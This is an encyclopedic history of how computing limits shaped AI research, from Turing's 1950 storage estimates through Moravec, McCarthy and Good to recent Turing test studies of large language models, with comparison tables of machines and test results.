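# Compute constraints in early AI research and the long wait for adequate hardware

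## How computing limits are measured and how they hold research back

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build machines that can do what people do with their minds, and its results have always depended on the computers available. Around 1950, when few electronic computers existed, researchers were already describing machines that could converse, reason and learn. Most of those abilities arrived decades later, on far more powerful computers. Researchers call the limits that hardware places on the field compute constraints, where compute means the amount of calculation a program uses or has available.

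Early computers could store only a tiny fraction of the data in a current language model. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, put the store of the computer then working at Manchester at 174,380 binary digits: 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 each and about 300 digits elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in November 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the file of K3's parameters at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 12.5 trillion binary digits, some 72 million times the Manchester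 store and about 12,500 times the billion digits that Turing thought enough for a machine to pass as human in a short typed conversation.

### Speed, memory, price and efficiency

Speed is the number of operations a machine performs per second. Older writing gives it in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and newer writing in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote that a computer vision program could track a white line on a mottled background at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS.

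These figures are rough. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (Shape of Code, 2016) points out that MIPS came into general use only in the 1980s. Knight, in an earlier survey, had to calculate each machine's speed from about 30 of its characteristics. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design, so only orders of magnitude mean much. Programs also don't always reach the speed a machine can offer. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors joined in a grid. Delays in passing data between the processors limited the program to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation.

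Memory is the amount of information a machine can hold, measured in binary digits (bits) or in bytes of eight bits. Moravec found that memory and speed had risen together throughout the history of computing, at about one megabyte per MIPS. A machine with that ratio can go through all its memory in about a second. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, a quarter of the usual ratio, so it felt fast but could run only small programs. Moravec calls a later model, with four megabytes at the same speed, intolerably slow.

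The total number of operations in a computation is the computer's speed multiplied by the running time. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took about 150 trillion instructions. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model that learns from data. Running the finished model takes additional operations, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, attribute part of the recent progress to letting models use more of them on intermediate steps before they answer.

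Price-performance is the computing speed a fixed sum of money buys. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted it in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per $1,000 and found a millionfold rise between 1940 and 1980. By his figures, a mid-1980s Sun-3 workstation delivered 0.1 MIPS per $1,000, and a cheap 1990 personal computer delivered 1.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. For example, one of Turing's puzzles is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program that starts at 51 and tries every number reaches the answer, 81, on its 31st attempt. A program that tries only perfect squares reaches it on its second, after 64. The second method is about 15 times as efficient on the same machine. Effective compute is training compute multiplied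 by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with ten times as many operations as the last one, using a method that needs half as many for the same result, effective compute grows twentyfold.

The table compares some machines. The IBM 704's price comes from McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, and the last two rows come from *Fast (past) evolution*, which compares a Belgian university's supercomputer with a laptop bought twenty years later. The Manchester speed is Moravec's figure for the earliest electronic computers in general, and the VAX memory is his figure for medium-sized computers of 1980. A dash means the source has no figure.

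| Year | Machine | Speed | Memory | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Manchester machine | a few thousand operations per second | 174,380 bits (0.02 MB) | – | Turing; Moravec |
| 1956 | IBM 704 | a good fraction of 1 MIPS | – | about $1.7 million | Moravec; McCallum |
| early 1980s | Digital VAX | 1 MIPS | about 1 MB | $100,000 | Moravec |
| 1984 | Apple Macintosh | 0.5 MIPS | 0.125 MB | – | Moravec |
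| 1994 | IBM SP2 supercomputer | 4.25 billion FLOP/s | 3 GB | about €1 million | *Fast (past) evolution* |
| 2014 | MacBook Air laptop | 41.6 billion FLOP/s | 8 GB | €1,300 | *Fast (past) evolution* |

Between the last two rows, price-performance rose about 7,500-fold, without adjusting for inflation. The laptop still falls far short of what a 2026 model needs, much more in memory than in speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. If each requires one multiplication and one addition, the model needs about 208 billion operations to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. The laptop could do that arithmetic in five seconds, while a 1-MIPS VAX would take more than two days, even if every instruction did one full arithmetic step. But the parameters of Kimi K3 would fill the laptop's memory 195 times over.

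### How a shortage delays research

Some programs cannot run at all, often because they do not fit in the machine's memory, and researchers then have no partial result to learn from. The Manchester machine's store could have held about 39,000 of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, with no room left for instructions. In other cases, there is no machine to run the program on. Charles Babbage never completed his mechanical computer. Turing recalled that Babbage had all the essential ideas of the digital computer in the nineteenth century, but that his design, about 100 times slower than the Manchester machine, was not a very attractive prospect at the time.

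Other programs run, but too slowly for anyone to improve them, because improving a program means running it, seeing where it fails, changing it and running it again. Moravec reports that some vision programs of the 1990s could pick out three-dimensional objects in clutter but took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine. Their designers could see perhaps eight results in a working day. At 10,000 MIPS the same programs would finish in about four seconds. EQP's five-week run would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS, and few people would start a run that long without knowing whether the program worked.

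Slow machines also shape which methods researchers choose. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS the best results came from efficient, hand-crafted programs. At 100 MIPS a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses with many adjustable numbers, and learning from examples set those numbers better than programmers could. For example, programs that read printed text around 1990 ran on 10-MIPS machines and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from samples. A researcher who compared the two approaches on a 1-MIPS machine would have been right to choose hand-crafting for that machine, but could easily have concluded that learning was worse in general.

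The same pressure may have affected whole fields. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out to Moravec that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they saw these problems as limited by processor speed. They worked instead in areas they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained. This kind of delay is the hardest to find in the historical record, because untried methods leave no failed programs.

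### Combinatorial explosion

Much early AI work treated thinking as search. The program lists the steps it could take, then the steps that could follow each of those, and looks for a sequence that reaches its goal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, gives the moves of a chess game and the inferences of a theorem prover as examples in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). With *b* options at every step, there are *b*^*d* sequences of *d* steps. With 30 options, ten steps give 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, sequences. A machine that checks a million sequences per second would need about 19 years to check them all. This exponential growth in the number of sequences as a search looks further ahead is called the combinatorial explosion.

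Faster hardware does little to offset this exponential growth. A machine 1,000 times faster finishes the ten steps in a week, but in the full 19 years it reaches only twelve, because two more steps multiply the work by 30 × 30 = 900. In general, a machine *k* times faster gains log *k* / log *b* steps in the same time, where *b* is the factor by which each step multiplies the work. Here the gain is 2.03 steps.

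Cutting down the options helps much more. Suppose a program can discard 24 of the 30 options at each step without losing the good ones. Ten steps then produce about 60 million sequences, which the slow machine can check in a minute. In 19 years, it could check sequences of nineteen steps instead of ten. But it is hard to tell which options are safe to discard. Turing noted in 1950 that a system of logic permits a very large number of steps at every stage, and that the choice among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". More than half a century later, McCarthy wrote that success in problem solving seemed to depend on properties of problems and methods that nobody had been able to identify precisely.

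Not all AI work faces combinatorial explosion. Moravec estimated that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image, so a machine 1,000 times faster makes 1,000 times as many detections in the same time. How much a field gains from new hardware depends a good deal on whether its problems grow combinatorially.

### Hardware overhang, and the two explanations of the delay

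In a hardware overhang, existing machines could run a far more capable program than anyone has yet written. McCarthy believed in 2007 that the field had long been in one, because the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Dan Clemmensen, another commentator on Moravec's article, guessed in 1998 that an engineer could match the speed of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion the year before, by adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed.

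An overhang matters for forecasting because one discovery could produce a large jump in ability on computers that people already own. A forecaster who watched only hardware would have no warning. The size of an overhang is very hard to estimate beforehand, since nobody knows how much speed and memory an unwritten program will need.

The main dispute about AI's early decades is whether researchers lacked adequate hardware or had enough of it (an overhang) and lacked ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was "hugely insufficient" for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, and that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS until 1990. McCarthy, his adviser, held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly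 put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Turing had also leaned towards this view, calling the problem "mainly one of programming", although the billion digits of storage he had in mind were more than 5,000 times what the Manchester machine had.

When a program matches people by doing an enormous amount of calculation, Moravec counts it as evidence that computing power had been lacking, while McCarthy counts it as evidence that the designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. Hanson's remark about avoided fields makes the matter harder to settle, because most of Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware come from fields where speed was the obvious limit. Hanson argued that if other parts of AI were short of knowledge instead, there was no particular reason to expect them to progress in the same way. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers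 suddenly received vastly more computing power, but maintained that under the circumstances of 1998 computing power limited the pace of progress.

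## Turing's estimate of the machine needed for conversation, 1948 to 1950

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine in the 1830s, about a century before anyone built a general-purpose computer. It would have been entirely mechanical, storing numbers on wheels and cards, and would have calculated faster than a person. Turing brought it up in 1950 because it showed that a computer need not be electrical. He argued that any digital computer can imitate any other, given enough storage, enough time and the right program. The Engine could therefore have run the Manchester computer's programs if Babbage had finished it and made its store large enough.

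Turing used the same equivalence to replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether one particular digital computer, given adequate storage and speed and a suitable program, could do well at what he called the imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, and the person tries to help. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

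Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage of about 10^9 binary digits could play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, and that Turing's separate criterion for success was that interrogators should go wrong as often as they do when a man in the machine's place pretends to be a woman. Researchers now usually require that interrogators do no better than chance, which means the machine has to win about half its games, rather than the 30% needed to fulfil Turing's prediction.

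### What Turing thought the machines lacked

Turing first named storage as the obstacle in a February 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory (reprinted in Jack Copeland, ed., *The Essential Turing*, 2004). He said that people took "acting like a machine" to mean a lack of adaptability because earlier machines had very little storage, and so no room for discretion. He put the memory of the human brain at about 10^10 binary digits and supposed that most of it held visual impressions. With a few million digits, he hoped to make real progress in a limited field such as chess. He wanted a machine that would learn from experience, perhaps by altering its own instructions, and thought such experiments could begin as soon as a reasonably large memory was available.

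According to Copeland in *The Essential Turing*, the laboratory had asked Post Office engineers to build the ACE, and in March 1946 the engineers hoped to have a minimal version ready by August or September. But they had a backlog of urgent work on the telephone network and could spare only two men, who finished a computer based on Turing's design about eight years later.

Turing wrote his report *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948 for a laboratory that had no computer on which he could try out his ideas. He described an infant's cortex as an "unorganised machine" that suitable training could organise. In his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Copeland explains that Turing tested the idea on a "paper machine", working through its steps by hand, as he also did with his chess program. He managed to organise the unorganised machine into a universal machine, one that can run any program, but thought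 his method too unlike the way people teach a child. By 1948 he was looking for a way to train machines as well as for more storage.

### The estimate of 1950

In 1950 Turing considered storage, speed and programming in turn. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game, at any rate against a blind man. That is half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a tenth of the lowest estimate for the whole brain. It was a guess, and he gave no calculation to support it. He considered 10^7 digits, about 57 times the Manchester store, practicable with the techniques of the day. Engineers would then need only a further hundredfold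 increase in fifty years to reach 10^9.

Turing thought computers were probably fast enough already. In machines of the time, the parts he compared to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He regarded this as a margin of safety that could cover many kinds of slowdown.

Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, if none of their work had to be thrown away. Working every day of the year, they would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, just over the storage he thought the machine needed. With 250 working days a year, the total falls to 7.5 × 10^8. The calculation gives some support to his remark that the problem was mainly one of programming. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which gave AI its name, would make largely the same judgement.

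### The child machine

Turing wanted a quicker method than this, so he considered how an adult mind develops from its state at birth through education and other experience. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. If so, programmers would have to write only the mechanism, and teaching would supply the rest. An experimenter would write a child program, teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

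Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. But a teacher who used only these signals could convey at most one binary digit with each. At one signal per second without a break, conveying 10^9 binary digits would take about 32 years. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, through which the machine could receive orders in some language. He left open whether the child program should be as simple as possible or contain a complete system of logical inference from the start. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

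Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, though the teacher might partly predict its behaviour. Conventional programmers, by contrast, aimed to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment of a calculation. He thought a machine that had learned its skills would make mistakes as people do, without being specially taught to.

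### From the 1990s to the first passes

By 2000, as Turing had predicted, an ordinary home computer could store 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The €1 million IBM SP2 supercomputer of 1994 already had 24 times as much memory. By Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS, a computer with 125 megabytes should run at about 125 MIPS, a speed desktop computers reached in the mid-1990s.

No program passed the test on those machines. From the early 1990s, programmers competed for the annual Loebner Prize by trying to fool a panel of expert judges with their systems. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), entrants won smaller prizes every year, but nobody won the grand prize for robustly passing the test, and the contest ended in 2020.

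In 2014, at an event that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London, a program brought the rate of correct identification below Turing's 70%. Eugene Goostman, a scripted chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human, so about 67% identified it correctly. Its supposed age and foreign English made odd answers and gaps in its knowledge easier to excuse.

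Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous numbers of examples, have since done better. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which they chatted with either a person or a language model. Players talking to a model recognised it only 60% of the time. But they had only one partner to judge, and two minutes instead of Turing's five.

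Jones and Bergen used the full form of the game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They had released their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in research studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine at once in a split window, and after at most five minutes chose the one they believed to be human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

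The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and to convince the interrogator it was human. In some games they also gave it the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the interrogators, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine over the real person.

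| Machine | Time limit | Games | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 123 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
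| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |

With the persona, both newer models passed, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. The 15-minute games, with 205 new participants, gave similar results. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa still beat Turing's 30% overall, although the undergraduates chose them in only 28% and 26% of games. Turing's 30% is a low threshold, since ELIZA came within seven percentage points of it in the five-minute games. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

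How well the result measures intelligence depends on what the interrogators asked. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's specimen questions cover a sonnet, a sum and a chess position. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such results show only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, in which people do not perform well. Bergen partly agrees. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes him as saying that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He thinks the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, the same strategy used by the witness who got the sum wrong. A model that answered every question as well as it could would be recognised as a machine.

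Later tests mostly point the same way. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. They had the model write its own persona instructions, and they set no time limit, so games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The clue that misled them most was colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a human writer. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges, but their success rate was clearly below Turing's 70% limit.

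Smaller models have done worse in live conversation. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues placed 17 people in three-minute group chats with four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. People picked out the humans 72% of the time, while random guessing would have succeeded one time in eight. The models' messages were more than three times as long as people's and had about half as many spelling mistakes. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers could tell human online discussions from those written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only 56% of the time, but they read finished text and could not question the writer.

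### Turing's figures beside a model that passed

LLaMa-3.1-405B is the smallest model with downloadable parameters known to have passed the live three-party test. Its 405 billion parameters, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, some 6,500 times Turing's estimate of 10^9. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, calls the estimate "ridiculously low" in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, although he gives it as 10^10. The comparison with LLaMa probably overstates Turing's error, because LLaMa also stores much that small talk never requires, such as several foreign languages and programming, and nobody has looked systematically for the smallest program that can pass. Still, even a 7-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes up 112 times Turing's figure. LLaMa's size lies within the range of 10^10 to 10^15 digits that Turing quoted for the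 whole brain, so his mistake was to suppose that conversation needs only a small part of that capacity.

Turing was right that such a machine would need to learn rather than be programmed entirely by hand. At his rate of 1,000 digits a day, sixty people would need almost 300,000 years to write out LLaMa's parameters. Training set them instead, as he proposed for the child machine, and the model's designers cannot tell from them what it will do. His two channels for teaching the machine also have modern counterparts. Jones and Bergen describe language models as learning from the statistics of language and from reinforcement learning feedback, which is a form of reward and punishment.

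Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Meta reported that it trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 95,000 years to read that text. A 1950 computer doing 3,000 operations a second would need about 400 trillion years to do the calculation, even if each of its operations were a full arithmetic step. Turing was right that people could not write the program by hand, but teaching the machine instead required hardware that did not exist.

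Turing's estimate of about fifty years was still roughly right. Eugene Goostman narrowly met his 70% threshold after 64 years, and language models met it after 73 years in the easier two-minute game and after 75 in the full one. For the language models, his accuracy was partly luck. He underestimated the storage and computing they would need, but hardware improved far more than the hundredfold he thought necessary. Hodges similarly says that miniaturisation went far beyond what Turing imagined.

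Turing's largest error was about speed. LLaMA takes about 810 billion operations to produce one token, so a 1950 machine would need nearly nine years per token. Turing had compared one electronic part with one nerve cell and found the part a thousand times faster. But tens of billions of nerve cells work at the same time, while the Manchester machine carried out one instruction after another. If one instruction does the work of one nerve cell, the machine was tens of millions of times too slow.

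Turing gave more weight to time in a 1952 radio discussion. The mathematician Max Newman objected that a routine for analysing chess completely would be useless if it took thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that this time factor was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty". Copeland quotes the exchange in his introduction to Turing's paper.

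## The founders' plans: better programs or better components, 1955 to 1973

Turing had called machine conversation mainly a problem of programming. Five years later, four American researchers took much the same view in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). They proposed that ten people spend two months in the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working on what they named artificial intelligence. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

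The first topic on their list was the computer itself. They allowed that existing speeds and memories might be too limited to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the main obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of existing machines. The group knew hardware well, since one of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had been responsible for designing the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. Their timetable also depended on this judgement, because they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on language, abstraction, problem solving or self-improvement in a single summer, which was too little time to build a much better computer.

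Other people expected AI to depend on better components. The best known was I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He compared computers with the brain, found that the brain had vastly more parts, and tried to estimate when engineers could make enough fast, cheap parts to match it. People in both camps forecast that AI would arrive in ten to twenty years.

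### The Logic Theorist and its machine

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, to prove logic theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logical axioms. The program worked backwards from a theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would imply it. To avoid trying every possible step, it used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to work.

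People first ran the Logic Theorist by hand, without a computer. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Simon's recollection of an evening in January 1956, when he and Newell wrote the program's rules and the contents of its memory on index cards. They gave one card each to Simon's wife and three children and to some graduate students, and each person acted as one component of the program.

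The program then ran on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. BRL (1961), a survey of computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, lists its memory as 4,096 words of magnetic core and 12,288 words on a rotating drum, with 40 binary digits in each word. The core therefore held 163,840 digits, slightly less than the whole store of the Manchester machine of 1950. With the drum, the total was 655,360 digits, about 1/1,500 of the storage Turing estimated a machine would need to converse. The drum was also slow, taking an average of 1,000 microseconds to reach a word, compared with 15 for core.

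Researchers could easily get time on the JOHNNIAC. According to HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, RAND moved most of its ordinary computing to rented IBM equipment in the late 1950s, and the JOHNNIAC became a "free good" for research. AI took up much of its time. Newell, Shaw and Simon also developed list processing there, a way of storing data in which each item carries the address of the next. This lets a program lengthen an expression as it runs without reserving space beforehand, but the addresses take up memory.

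The Logic Theorist attempted the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica* and proved 38. It spent 12 minutes on one proof and 23 minutes on one failed attempt. Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory, although its designers knew of one theorem that it could never prove and suspected the same of another. Judging by these results alone, the program seems to have needed a bigger and faster machine.

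The logician Hao Wang showed that most of the trouble lay in the earlier program. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a different one for an IBM 704. He reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that it proved the same 52 theorems in less than five minutes, or under half a minute excluding card reading and printing. It proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia Mathematica* in about 37 minutes, of which proving took less than three.

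Wang's program never had to choose among many possible next steps. It wrote each theorem with an arrow, which means that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. Then it removed the logical words one at a time by fixed rules. The theorem that cost the Logic Theorist 12 minutes states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang's program proved it like this:

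- Start with: not (P or Q) → not P.
- Move the left side across the arrow and drop its "not": → not P, (P or Q).
- Move "not P" back across in the same way: P → (P or Q).
- Replace "or" with a comma: P → P, Q.

P now stands on both sides of the arrow, so the theorem holds. Every step leaves a simpler expression, so the process must end, and if the statement is not a theorem, the last line provides a counterexample. Some rules split one line into two, so the number of lines can still grow exponentially for long statements, but the book's theorems are short.

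The calculation for this theorem took less than a quarter of a second, at least 2,900 times faster than the Logic Theorist. Some of that gain came from the faster machine. The JOHNNIAC ran about 33,000 instructions per second if each instruction accessed core memory twice, and the 704 ran fewer than a million. The machine therefore accounts for at most a factor of 30, which leaves a factor of nearly 100 for the method, unless the Logic Theorist spent most of its time waiting for data from the drum.

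Newell, Shaw and Simon had dismissed automatic procedures, arguing that they would need thousands of years to prove this same theorem. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure. In their defence, they wanted to learn how people find proofs, and Wang's method guarantees an answer only in parts of logic simple enough to allow that guarantee. Wang conceded that the two approaches were basically different. But the comparison supports the Dartmouth proposal better than the Logic Theorist did, since Wang's better program found proofs almost at once on a computer already in use.

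Wang's second program had a different fault. It formed logical statements from basic symbols, tested them and was meant to keep only the theorems that were not trivial. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems on tape. Wang found the result disappointing because his crude rules for recognising trivial theorems had excluded too few, and a faster computer would only have stored trivial theorems sooner.

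### Newell and Simon's predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell were much more confident about what programs could soon do. In an address to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, they made four predictions. Within ten years, a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. By then, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

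Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at length. They did not ask for a new machine, writing of intuition, insight and learning that "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit them also". They admitted that successful examples were still very few. These included their own theorem prover, a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and one that composed music on the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois.

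None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years late and, as Conversable Economist points out, with vastly more powerful computers. EQP's 1996 proof in algebra probably satisfies half of the second prediction, since the computer proved the theorem but people had proposed it. Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* still used that prediction to judge how well programs could discover mathematics. The music prediction is hard to score, because a competent judge had already told Simon that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting. In psychology, Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that Simon continued to regard programs as theories for the rest of his career, but that for almost anyone else this was a bold claim. Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech.

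Chess is the most useful case for judging the role of hardware. Several programs could already play rudimentary chess, so Simon and Newell thought that reaching championship level was a matter of better heuristics. They did not estimate how much calculation a champion would need. Good attempted that kind of estimate for thinking in general.

### Good's forecasts, 1959 to 1965

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. That puts its arrival around 1979, with a range from about 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that people would build such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

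Good's main argument against an early date was the number of nerve cells, which he put at about 5 billion in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and 10 billion in the whole brain. His argument for an early date was that he expected electronic units to be very small and cheap within ten years, more reliable than nerve cells and perhaps a million times as fast. He had taken an interest in the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's machine with randomly connected artificial neurons, and thought the efficient design would join networks like it to an ordinary computer. The computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the network would do the rest.

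Good estimated that a machine good enough to be set to design a better one would cost $100 million, about 59 times the price of an IBM 704. An "explosion" of improvement would follow. He also thought that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no good machine to many exceedingly good ones. He therefore particularly valued the work on ordinary computers, where partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

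Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) gave a single date, 1978. By then he was more impressed with programming. Programs had proved elementary theorems, sometimes better than their programmers would have. One proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. He said that improvements in computers and in programming were greatly accelerating the work, "especially the latter". But he suspected that programming alone might not be enough for a computer to understand ordinary typed language, and that this might require a machine with a network resembling the brain's.

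He then argued that the hard problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that most of the remaining progress would come from making the machine larger. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than the baby machine. He based his cost estimate on 10 billion nerve cells with perhaps a hundred branches each. He admitted that the estimate might be too high, since future components would be about a million times faster than a nerve cell.

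One of his notes records an early warning from the information scientist R. A. Fairthorne that tests of artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components. He compared this to mechanical engineering, where a small model can behave differently from the full-size structure. If Fairthorne was right, researchers in 1962, who could not build large networks, could not have learned from small ones whether large ones would work.

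### The hardware argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compared computers with the brain more fully. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued from numbers that it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a huge number of its parts working at the same time.

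Good's reasoning starts with speed. A nerve cell cannot fire again for about a millisecond after firing, so it can fire at most about 1,000 times a second. Good was confident that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, which would make one electronic part a million times as fast as one nerve cell. But the cortex has about 5 billion cells, all able to work at once, so at full rate they could fire 5,000 billion times a second. A computer doing one operation per pulse would be 5,000 times too slow, and would need at least 5,000 parts working together to catch up. Good left the final multiplication to his readers. The result is a minimum, because each cell also has thousands of connections to other cells. If each connection counts as a separate operation, the computer would be millions of times too slow.

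Good gave the electronic part a speed advantage a thousand times larger than Turing had, but unlike Turing he also counted the cells.

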